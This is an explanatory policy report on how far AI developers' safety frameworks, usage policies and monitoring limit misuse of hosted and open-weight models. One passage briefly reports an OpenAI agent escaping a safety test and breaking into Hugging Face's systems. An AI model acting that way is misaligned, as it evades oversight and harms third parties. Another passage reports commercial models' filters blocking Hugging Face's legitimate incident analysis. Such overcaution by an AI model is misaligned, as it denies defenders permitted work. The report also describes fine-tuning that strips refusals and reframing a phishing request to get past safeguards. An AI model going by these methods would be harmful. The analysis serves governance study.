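# Whether AI developers' safety commitments reduce risks from downstream and open-weight use

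## What developers promise and where their control over a model ends

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publicly promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promise to forbid harmful uses and to watch for customers who break the rules. A firm may then build a tutoring app or a credit-risk tool on a model it did not train, and a hobbyist may copy a model onto a home computer and retrain it. Both are downstream developers, meaning people or firms that modify a model someone else trained or build a product on it. How much the original company's promises can affect downstream use depends heavily on whose computer the model runs on.

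### Weights, hosted models and downloaded models

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that applies them to text. Developers set the weights in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained model is portable. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion weights, fits in a file of about 61 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

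With a hosted model, that file stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Users send requests to those servers, which run the model and return only the answer. The developer can therefore inspect the request, block the answer, close the account, or quickly replace the model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without their requests leaving their own machine. They can also change the weights, most commonly by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Fine-tuning can add abilities, but it can also undo refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

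"Open-weight" is narrower than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish the terms because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still run and alter it, which is what matters for misuse and is also the source of the benefits. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights help groups that could never afford to train a model themselves, allow fine-tuning for minority languages, let users keep sensitive data on their own devices, and increase the number of researchers who can look for flaws.

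### The range of release modes

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access that developers can give to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Later authors have divided this range slightly differently. Five modes of release matter for developers' control over a model.

- **Restricted partners.** The developer lets selected organisations use the model and nobody else.
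- **Public service.** Anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through an app, or through an interface that lets other firms' software send it requests.
- **Fine-tuning through a service.** The customer uploads training examples, the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered model without ever receiving the file.
- **Gated download.** The file leaves the developer's hands, but only after the applicant has identified themselves, accepted a licence or won approval.
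- **Open download.** Anyone can take the file.

A developer can also move along this range over time. In a staged release, it gives access first to selected users, then to a wider group, and publishes the weights last, if at all. This gives the developer time to notice unexpected uses while it can still change the plan.

Developers lose the most control over a model when they make it available for download rather than only as a hosted service. They can screen the people who download it, but they cannot control who receives copies from those people. They also cannot undo the release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this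 with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. If that model had shown a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but Hugging Face and similar sites can still limit access by taking the model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal does little to stop people who have already saved a copy or uploaded one elsewhere.

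### Three kinds of commitment

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

A usage policy is a list of forbidden uses that a developer attaches to a service or model licence. For example, the first general rule in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans illegal activity, and the policy allows contracts that adjust the restrictions for certain government customers.

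Monitoring with enforcement means looking for breaches and acting on them, usually by blocking a request or closing an account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts the number of accounts banned in the first half of 2026 at 11.4 million. That figure covers breaches of several sets of rules, including Anthropic's limits on which countries it serves, so it is not a count of attempted harms.

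Such a count also would not show by itself that monitoring reduces risk. A promise reduces risk if less harm happens than would have happened without it. If a company bans a fraudster who then carries on with another company's model, the company has kept its promise, but the victims are no better off. If a company would have run the same filters anyway to protect its reputation, the filters may prevent harm, but the promise adds nothing. A safeguard that some people get around can still reduce risk a good deal if most of the people it stops give up. The similar comparison for a new model's release concerns marginal risk, the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Each of these comparisons includes a course of events that nobody can observe, so most of the evidence on the subject is indirect.

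### Four points at which a commitment can act

**The decision to release.** A developer can hold a model back, restrict it to partners, or offer it only as a service. It can withdraw a hosted model at any time, but it cannot undo the release of open weights. OpenAI acknowledged in its gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Testing before release therefore matters much more for open-weight models.

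**Safeguards inside the weights.** Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests. They can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, mainly with hazardous biological knowledge. These are the only technical safeguards that remain in every copy of the weights without anyone's cooperation. But anyone who has the weights can attack the safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is tamper resistance, which means making them slow and expensive to remove.

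External safeguards are the filters, monitors and account checks that run alongside a model but are not part of its weights. Bengio and colleagues rate filters on requests and answers as very effective against both accidents and misuse, though filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. A developer can publish its filters with a downloadable model, and a firm that runs the model for its own customers may well want them, but someone who intends harm will leave them off. OpenAI warned businesses that they might have to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products.

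Customers must accept the usage policy to get access to a hosted service, and the developer can often see a breach and end their access. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, notes that Anthropic's rules also cover people who reach its Claude models through resellers and other firms' apps.

Usage restrictions have a weaker legal basis when models are downloaded. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found that only 21.2% referred to a usage policy, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use and change the model for any purpose, which conflicts with a separate list of forbidden purposes. OpenAI released gpt-oss with both an Apache 2.0 licence and a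 usage policy. Chae and colleagues add that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user never actively accepted, and that copyright, on which these licences rest, may not cover weights.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) accepts most of these obstacles but reasonably argues that private companies will probably comply anyway, because a breach carries legal risk, and that most users have no interest in producing forbidden content. Such terms are therefore likely to work best on users who were not the main concern. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese users adapted Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

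### One request by three routes

Suppose someone wants emails that imitate a bank and persuade pensioners to hand over their passwords. He can type the request into a developer's own chat service, a marketing app that a small firm has built on that service, or a model downloaded to his own computer.

| Point of control | Developer's chat service | App built on the service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
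| Decision to release | Can still be reversed | Can still be reversed | Final |
| Safeguards inside the weights | Work, and the user cannot alter them | Work, unless the firm's fine-tuning has weakened them | Work until someone removes them |
| External safeguards | Developer's filters and account checks | Developer's filters; weaker sight of the individual | Only what the user installs |
| Contract terms | Enforceable by closing the account | Enforceable mainly against the firm | Hard to enforce |

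On the chat service, the model will probably decline. If he rewrites the request as a staff training exercise and the model complies, a filter may still catch the emails. If it doesn't, a monitor may flag the account for requesting forty versions, and the developer can ban it under the usage policy. He can open another account, but each of these safeguards could have stopped him, and the developer may have learned something it can use to improve the filter.

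When someone misuses a model through a small firm's advertising app, their requests still pass through the developer's servers, so the refusal training and filters still operate. But unless the firm passes on an identifier for each user, the developer can't tell who sent a request, because it arrives under the firm's account among thousands of requests for ordinary advertisements. The developer can press the firm to find the culprit or cut off the firm, which cuts off all its honest customers too. Much therefore depends on whether the firm runs its own checks.

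When someone runs a downloaded copy of a model, its refusal is the only obstacle. They can keep rewording the request with nobody watching, fine-tune the refusals away, or look for an uncensored model, a copy from which somebody else has already removed them. The licence may forbid all of this, but the developer has no way of knowing it has happened.

In a mixed case, the marketing firm might run an open-weight model on its own servers and offer it to the public. Its customers then face filters and account checks again, but the firm chooses these safeguards, and the original developer's promises do not cover them.

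### Misuse and accident

Unlike the man in that example, some downstream developers cause harm without intending to. The best-documented way this happens is through fine-tuning.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a hosted model's safety training. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests. An automated judge put 31.8% of the replies in the most harmful category. When the team mixed 250 examples of safe behaviour into the same data, the share fell to 21.8%, and adding more examples helped little. A developer that runs the training itself can add such examples to every customer's data, but it can only recommend this to people who download the weights.

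Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless data from up to five fields, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than before. The size of the drop varied widely. Mathematics data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44, and one model's rate fell from 78.1% to 13.6% after training on computer code. These were single runs with one training recipe, on models of three to eight billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to much larger models. They do show that it is hard to tell from the subject of the training data whether a fine-tuned model is still safe.

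A downstream developer may not notice that fine-tuning has made a model less safe. In one case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general safety tests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, which looks tolerable. But on prompts that pushed it towards unlawful discrimination, it justified decisions by sex, religion or similar traits in 95.8% of its answers, up from 66.7% before the training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*) think that most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that they are deploying a less safe model.

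The original developer can do more about accidents of this sort than about deliberate misuse, even after it has given the weights away. Warnings, test suites and ready-made filters are useless against the man with the phishing emails, but a hospital or a lender has good reason to use them. Repair can also be quick. Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a medical assistant on 8,000 consultations, and its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A correction to the weights that took about four seconds raised the rate to 72.0%, recovering roughly half of the loss, without lowering the model's score on medical exam questions.

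## When one developer's restraint lowers total risk

Users blocked by one company's model can often switch to another company's, if it has weaker safeguards and is good enough for the job. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes a similar one after minimal testing. A determined misuser is therefore constrained only by the safeguards on the least guarded model that can do what he wants.

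One developer's restraint can reduce harm even when people can switch to another company's unguarded model. An unguarded model of equal ability usually arrives later than the guarded one, so restraint delays misuse. Some of the people blocked by the safeguards also never move to another model.

### A worked illustration

Suppose people make h attempts a month to misuse some ability, such as writing attack code, and a developer's safeguards block a share b of them. After L months, the capability lag, someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability and no effective safeguards. From then on, a share s of the blocked users switch to it. Over a period of T months, the number of attempts stopped is:

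h × b × [L + (1 − s)(T − L)]

For the first L months, every blocked attempt stays blocked. After that, only the attempts of people who do not switch stay blocked.

Suppose, for illustration, that users make ten attempts a month for two years, safeguards block 80% of them, and 70% of blocked users switch after a lag of five months. The safeguards block eight attempts a month, or 40 over the first five months. Over the other 19 months, 30% of blocked users do not switch, which adds about 46. In total, the safeguards stop about 86 of the 240 attempts.

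| Assumptions | Attempts stopped, of 240 |
|---|---|
| As above | 86 |
| No unguarded equivalent appears within two years | 192 |
| An unguarded equivalent exists from the start | 58 |
| All blocked users switch | 40 |
| Half of blocked users switch | 116 |
| Safeguards block 95% instead of 80% | 102 |
| Lag of eight months instead of five | 102 |

In this example, three more months of lag reduce risk about as much as near-perfect filters. But the developer of a hosted model has little control over the lag, beyond protecting its own weights from theft, because the lag ends when any developer publishes an equivalent model without safeguards. Restraint therefore helps most when it comes from the developer that would otherwise publish first, since its delay keeps every other company's safeguards useful for longer. It helps much less if a competitor is about to publish an equivalent model.

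The delay also stops a smaller share of attempts over longer periods. Over five years, the same safeguards would stop 29% of attempts rather than 36%, and the figure would eventually approach 24%, the share stopped because some people never switch.

### How many people switch

The evidence on when one developer's restraint lowers total risk is mostly reasoning rather than measurement. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines when a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing the total risk of misuse. Bad actors would have to know that the competitor's model could help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The paper treats the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely. A would-be terrorist might try a famous model rather than a more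 helpful one he has never heard of, and moving from a hosted model to a downloaded one can take hardware and technical skill.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open weights, but raises concerns about highly motivated malicious actors. So s is probably low among casual misusers and close to one among well-resourced groups. If those groups cause most of the severe harm, counting attempts will overstate how much harm restraint prevents. Uncensored models also raise s among casual misusers, because one skilled person can make a copy that everyone else can download.

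Substitution matters much less for accidents, because a patient who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot did not seek out the least careful one. Williams and colleagues note that accidental harm probably grows with the number of people exposed, so a company that weakens its safeguards adds to the total harm even if a competitor has already done the same.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights every attempt equally, but models improve, and an attempt with next year's model may do much more damage than one with today's. If developers guard each new generation for five months, misusers will always have abilities that are at least five months old. This delay matters more when dangerous abilities are growing quickly.

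The formula also leaves out the developer's chance to detect attempts on a hosted service and learn from them. An open release may change b, because attackers can use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.

The most important omission is probably what defenders do with the delay. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) distinguishes safeguards that make misuse harder from wider social defences, which make attempts less likely to succeed or less harmful if they do. Using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure is one such social defence. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that how well such measures work depends on how long malicious actors take to get a dangerous ability after leading labs tell governments about it. If hospitals repair their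 software during a five-month delay, that could prevent far more harm than blocking 40 attempts. If nobody uses the time, blocking those attempts is the delay's only benefit.

### When restriction delays the defenders

Withholding a model can also hinder people trying to protect themselves. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or train a copy on a hosted model's answers, but a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't.

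*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this into a mathematical comparison. It assumes that each group obtains an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the group's expected wait is 1/λ years and the chance it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). If the model would add q to a group's ability, releasing it increases that group's expected ability after t years by q × e^(−λt).

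In Commey's baseline, the rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to both, then after one year release has given attackers 39% of its full value and defenders 50%, so restriction hurts the defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the figures are 82% and 22%, and release mostly helps the attackers.

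Casual misusers complicate the result. They have few other ways to get the ability, so release gives them nearly all of it. Commey therefore does not conclude that release is better whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. The paper compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

- Open weights with default safeguards did best in 43.6% of cases.
- Early access for selected defenders, followed by open release, did best in 31.3%.
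- Permanently controlled access did best in 18.3%.
- Open weights with minimal restrictions did best in 6.8%.

These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of cases under Commey's narrower range and in 32.3% under the wider one. The effect of particular assumptions is more informative. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range with the least casual misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Default safeguards can be worth having even though experts can remove them, because they still deter casual misusers.

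Early access for defenders works only if they finish deploying protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's baseline rates, defenders who get a one-year head start have about a 70% chance of doing so. If defenders are slow (a rate of 0.5) and attackers are fast (a rate of 4), the chance is 11%, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve it.

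### The marginal-risk test

Release decisions usually take account of substitution by estimating a model's marginal risk, or what it adds to the existing danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step test for open weights:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
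3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied a test for added risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies may still be right, but they are not enough to demonstrate added risk.

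In one of their examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged that open models added little risk because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. In another, fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable added risk. Open image models made it easy for non-experts to produce such images, ran on ordinary laptops, and had already caused documented harm.

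The February 2024 judgement about software flaws relied partly on its authors knowing of no successful malicious use, and on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was arguing that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk. A marginal-risk finding therefore needs updating. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends the marginal-risk test, but argues that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. It proposes deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison.

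The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used a similar test in its 2024 report on open weights. The *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed models of the same kind, greater than the risk from other technologies, including smaller AI models, and added by future releases beyond the risk from models already available. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) recommended monitoring, without restrictions on "currently available systems", and *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* kept open the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

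NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. It acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release.

### How small increases compound

Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each release raises the existing level of risk by 5%. Total risk then rises by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

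The abstract of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces this problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with the most dangerous models already available, a baseline that rises with every release, or with a fixed point, such as the technology of 2023, which would show the whole 63%. Developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects a baseline that includes every available model, because some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards.

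The objection applies when releases add real risk but too little for anyone to measure reliably, which plausibly describes many releases. It does not apply to releases that add no risk, because then there is nothing to accumulate. A fixed baseline helps show whether total risk has become unacceptable, but not how much difference a developer's own decision makes, so there is good reason to report both comparisons.

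Some companies have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic said in its framework at the time that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI had a similar clause, but promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

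These clauses account for substitution, but they could let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. Companies also have limited information about one another's safeguards and may underestimate them.

### The case for open release

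The argument became very public in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. According to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) that Huang called open-weight models essential to the safe and secure adoption of AI.

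Both sides have money at stake. The Straits Times notes that cheaper open models could direct more AI revenue towards hardware, which Nvidia sells. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to hosted models, were lobbying for tighter controls.

Supporters of openness argue that it helps defenders. 吕 (2026), in *硅谷推翻“闭源安全叙事”，2.8万亿参数中国大模型重构AI开放秩序*, describes a case from the same month, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a safety test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 attack records with American commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders while they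 are responding to an attack, but open weights may not have been the only solution, since a hosted service could have approved Hugging Face for this work in advance.

Openness also allows more scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers need weights for several kinds of safety research, and that companies make results harder to reproduce when they retire hosted models. They add that some research also needs the training data. Some experts compare open models with Linux, the free operating system whose large community finds and repairs flaws. The comparison works well for honest users, who want the repaired version, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to install a safer model.

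The argument about power depends less on technical details. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks preventing mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. 吕 reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July that if only a few institutions had superintelligence, they would gain controlling influence over the economy, science and politics. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open weights let more people decide what a model may do, but doubt that open weights will reduce concentration among companies that supply chips and computing.

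### Whether restricting weights misses the target

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative would move risk rather than reduce it. Users would turn to informal channels or to providers outside Western regulation, where nobody could audit what they did. Countries that cannot train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign services.

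As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but the chips and services already existed. Evading restrictions on a model is much harder if nobody has published or leaked its weights.

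Gomes also notes that fine-tuning can remove the safety training of hosted models, as Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so restricting weights does not fix that weakness. Toh and Jain (2026) reply in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a company can detect an attack made through its own fine-tuning service and withdraw access, but can do neither with a downloaded copy.

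Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a more cautious approach to open release than Huang, according to *Media Monitor*. Toh and Jain set out a cautious position in detail. They would keep open weights for less capable models, preserving many of the benefits for education and research, and give only vetted organisations access to the most capable ones. Seger's position is compatible with some of this. Earlier work by Seger and colleagues, which Toh and Jain cite, recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable systems and proposed staged release and gated access instead.

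The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof. The AI Frontiers essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would allow powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. This puts the burden on those who want a restriction. NTIA's point about timing is a serious problem for this approach when the possible harm is severe and the release is irreversible. Toh and Jain put the burden on the developer, and would have regulators or independent bodies, rather than AI companies, decide who gets access. That addresses only part of the concern about concentrated power. Their system would also need the cooperation of every developer near the frontier, because a single comparable open release would end the delay for all the others.

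## What safety frameworks and laws require of released models

A company's safety framework covers only its own models. Most of the promises in these frameworks are conditional. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the company will add particular safeguards or hold the model back. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced this idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Laws in California and the EU now require the largest developers to have similar frameworks, but let them choose most of the thresholds.

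### How an if-then promise works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a typical example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which METR quotes in full. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole production process without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

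OpenAI first applied the Critical label in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, its Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The label meant that OpenAI had to use stronger safeguards. But a company can change the rules between models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems and early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical.

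Several companies measure danger against a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. A competitor's release of an equally dangerous model therefore does not exempt a company's model from these thresholds. Competitors can still affect how a company responds to the risk. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the ground that other companies' models pose similar risks, but this requires explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

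### What eight companies promise

Developers word their commitments quite differently. The entries below for Anthropic and Meta come from their 2026 frameworks, and the rest come from the versions METR compared in December 2025.

| Company | What triggers action | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" |
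| OpenAI | High and Critical thresholds | "We do not deploy" High models until safeguards suffice |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Levels at which unmitigated models "may pose heightened risk" |
| Meta | High and Critical thresholds | Deploy only if mitigations are "defined, implemented and validated" |
| Microsoft | Ratings from low to critical | Ratings inform "decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" |
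| Amazon | Critical Capability Thresholds | The team "will apply appropriate safeguards" |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds | Measures that xAI "may utilize" |
| Nvidia | Risk categories based on ability, intended use and autonomy | Conditions for halting development, but none for halting deployment |

xAI could ignore its own thresholds without breaking its promise, because the promise is worded with "may" rather than "will." Nvidia's omission matters most for open weights, because a decision not to deploy is the only safeguard that nobody can later remove.

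METR identifies nine elements common to the frameworks, such as capability thresholds, testing schedules and protection of the weights against theft. None of the nine deals specifically with publishing weights, modified copies or firms that build on a model. The thresholds METR quotes from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are no lower for models the company intends to publish, even though most of these companies have published open-weight models. General thresholds can still cover an open release. OpenAI, for example, assessed its gpt-oss models against the same High thresholds it uses for hosted ones.

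Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, distinguishes five kinds of deployment, from internal use to open release, and Meta considers the planned kind when choosing tests and safeguards. Meta promises to publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model, whether open or closed, and to update it if circumstances, such as a move from closed deployment to open release, materially change its assessment.

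Meta assigns each model a risk level before adding safeguards. It can deploy a High model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to that of a moderate one. In principle, Meta could host a High model behind filters but could not publish its weights unless safeguards inside the weights reduced the risk enough on their own. Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision. The trade publication Verdict reported in August 2026 that Meta had assessed its small Muse Glimmer model under this framework for open-weight release.

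Under the framework, a version of a model with minor fine-tuning or added tools is also "presumed to inherit the same risk threshold" as the original and needs at least equivalent safeguards. This rule is reasonable for Meta's own variants. Because Meta sets the risk level before adding safeguards, removing a model's refusals would not change that level, though further training in virology might. But Meta cannot apply the rule to someone who has downloaded the weights and never agreed to it.

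Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, does not cover publishing weights or customers' fine-tuning. It mentions downstream deployment only in requiring an official to check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so the lack of rules on publishing them has little practical effect on its own models. However, the policy's recommendations for the whole industry effectively rule out open release of the most dangerous models. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, developers should argue convincingly that small groups will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through "theft of model weights". A developer could hardly meet that standard after publishing the weights.

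None of the policy's four thresholds specifically covers cyberattacks, a more surprising omission given Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models. Anthropic says it handles some other risks through its usage policy.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's earlier frameworks committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The company replaced this approach in February (Anthropic, 2026). It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones continue, the careless ones will determine how fast AI development proceeds.

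*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises a company won't honour. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Two of the remaining commitments apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace its research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has no clear lead but has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. The second commitment is fragile because it would no longer apply if even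 one developer published a model of this ability without good safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, which is much weaker than committing to one.

### Safeguards that need a hosted model

Most of the safeguards that companies rely on once a model crosses a threshold require control of the computers that run it. Anthropic's "ASL-3 protections", for instance, include filters for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for reporting ways around the filters, and intelligence about attackers.

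| Safeguard | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Work only where the person running the model installs them |
| Exemptions for trusted users | Serve no purpose, because anyone can run the model unfiltered |
| Monitoring and account bans | Work only on the developer's own service |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | Still reveal flaws, but users can ignore the fix |
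| Protection against theft of weights | No longer useful for that model |
| Emergency shutdown | Stops only the developer's own machines |

OpenAI's most recent measures also depend on OpenAI controlling the hardware. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes safeguards that OpenAI announced on 18 November for research, internal use and public deployment. OpenAI trains new models without an internet connection, and automatically halts the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop the output of models in research use within 35 seconds of an order. These measures may do a good deal to prevent accidents before release, but OpenAI could not stop a model once it had published the weights.

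Without breaking its commitments, a company could therefore correctly conclude that a hosted model is safe enough with filters and monitoring, then publish the weights and lose the safeguards that conclusion depended on. Meta's promise to reconsider the risk when a model goes from closed to open addresses this gap directly.

### A framework written for open weights

In November 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models of any kind. It adapts a more general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For models of intermediate risk, the general framework relied on checking users' identities, limiting what people could send and receive through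 a service, and overseeing deployments. The new framework notes that a developer loses all three safeguards when it publishes the weights.

The framework asks developers to judge risk along four dimensions.

- **Deployment environment** means where and under what controls people use the model. A hosted model runs within limits set by its provider, but people may run a downloaded one in a hospital, a bank or a bedroom.
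- **Threat source** means who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's.
- **Enabling capability** means the abilities that make a particular harm possible. For open weights, the developer should assess what a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, rather than how the original model behaves.
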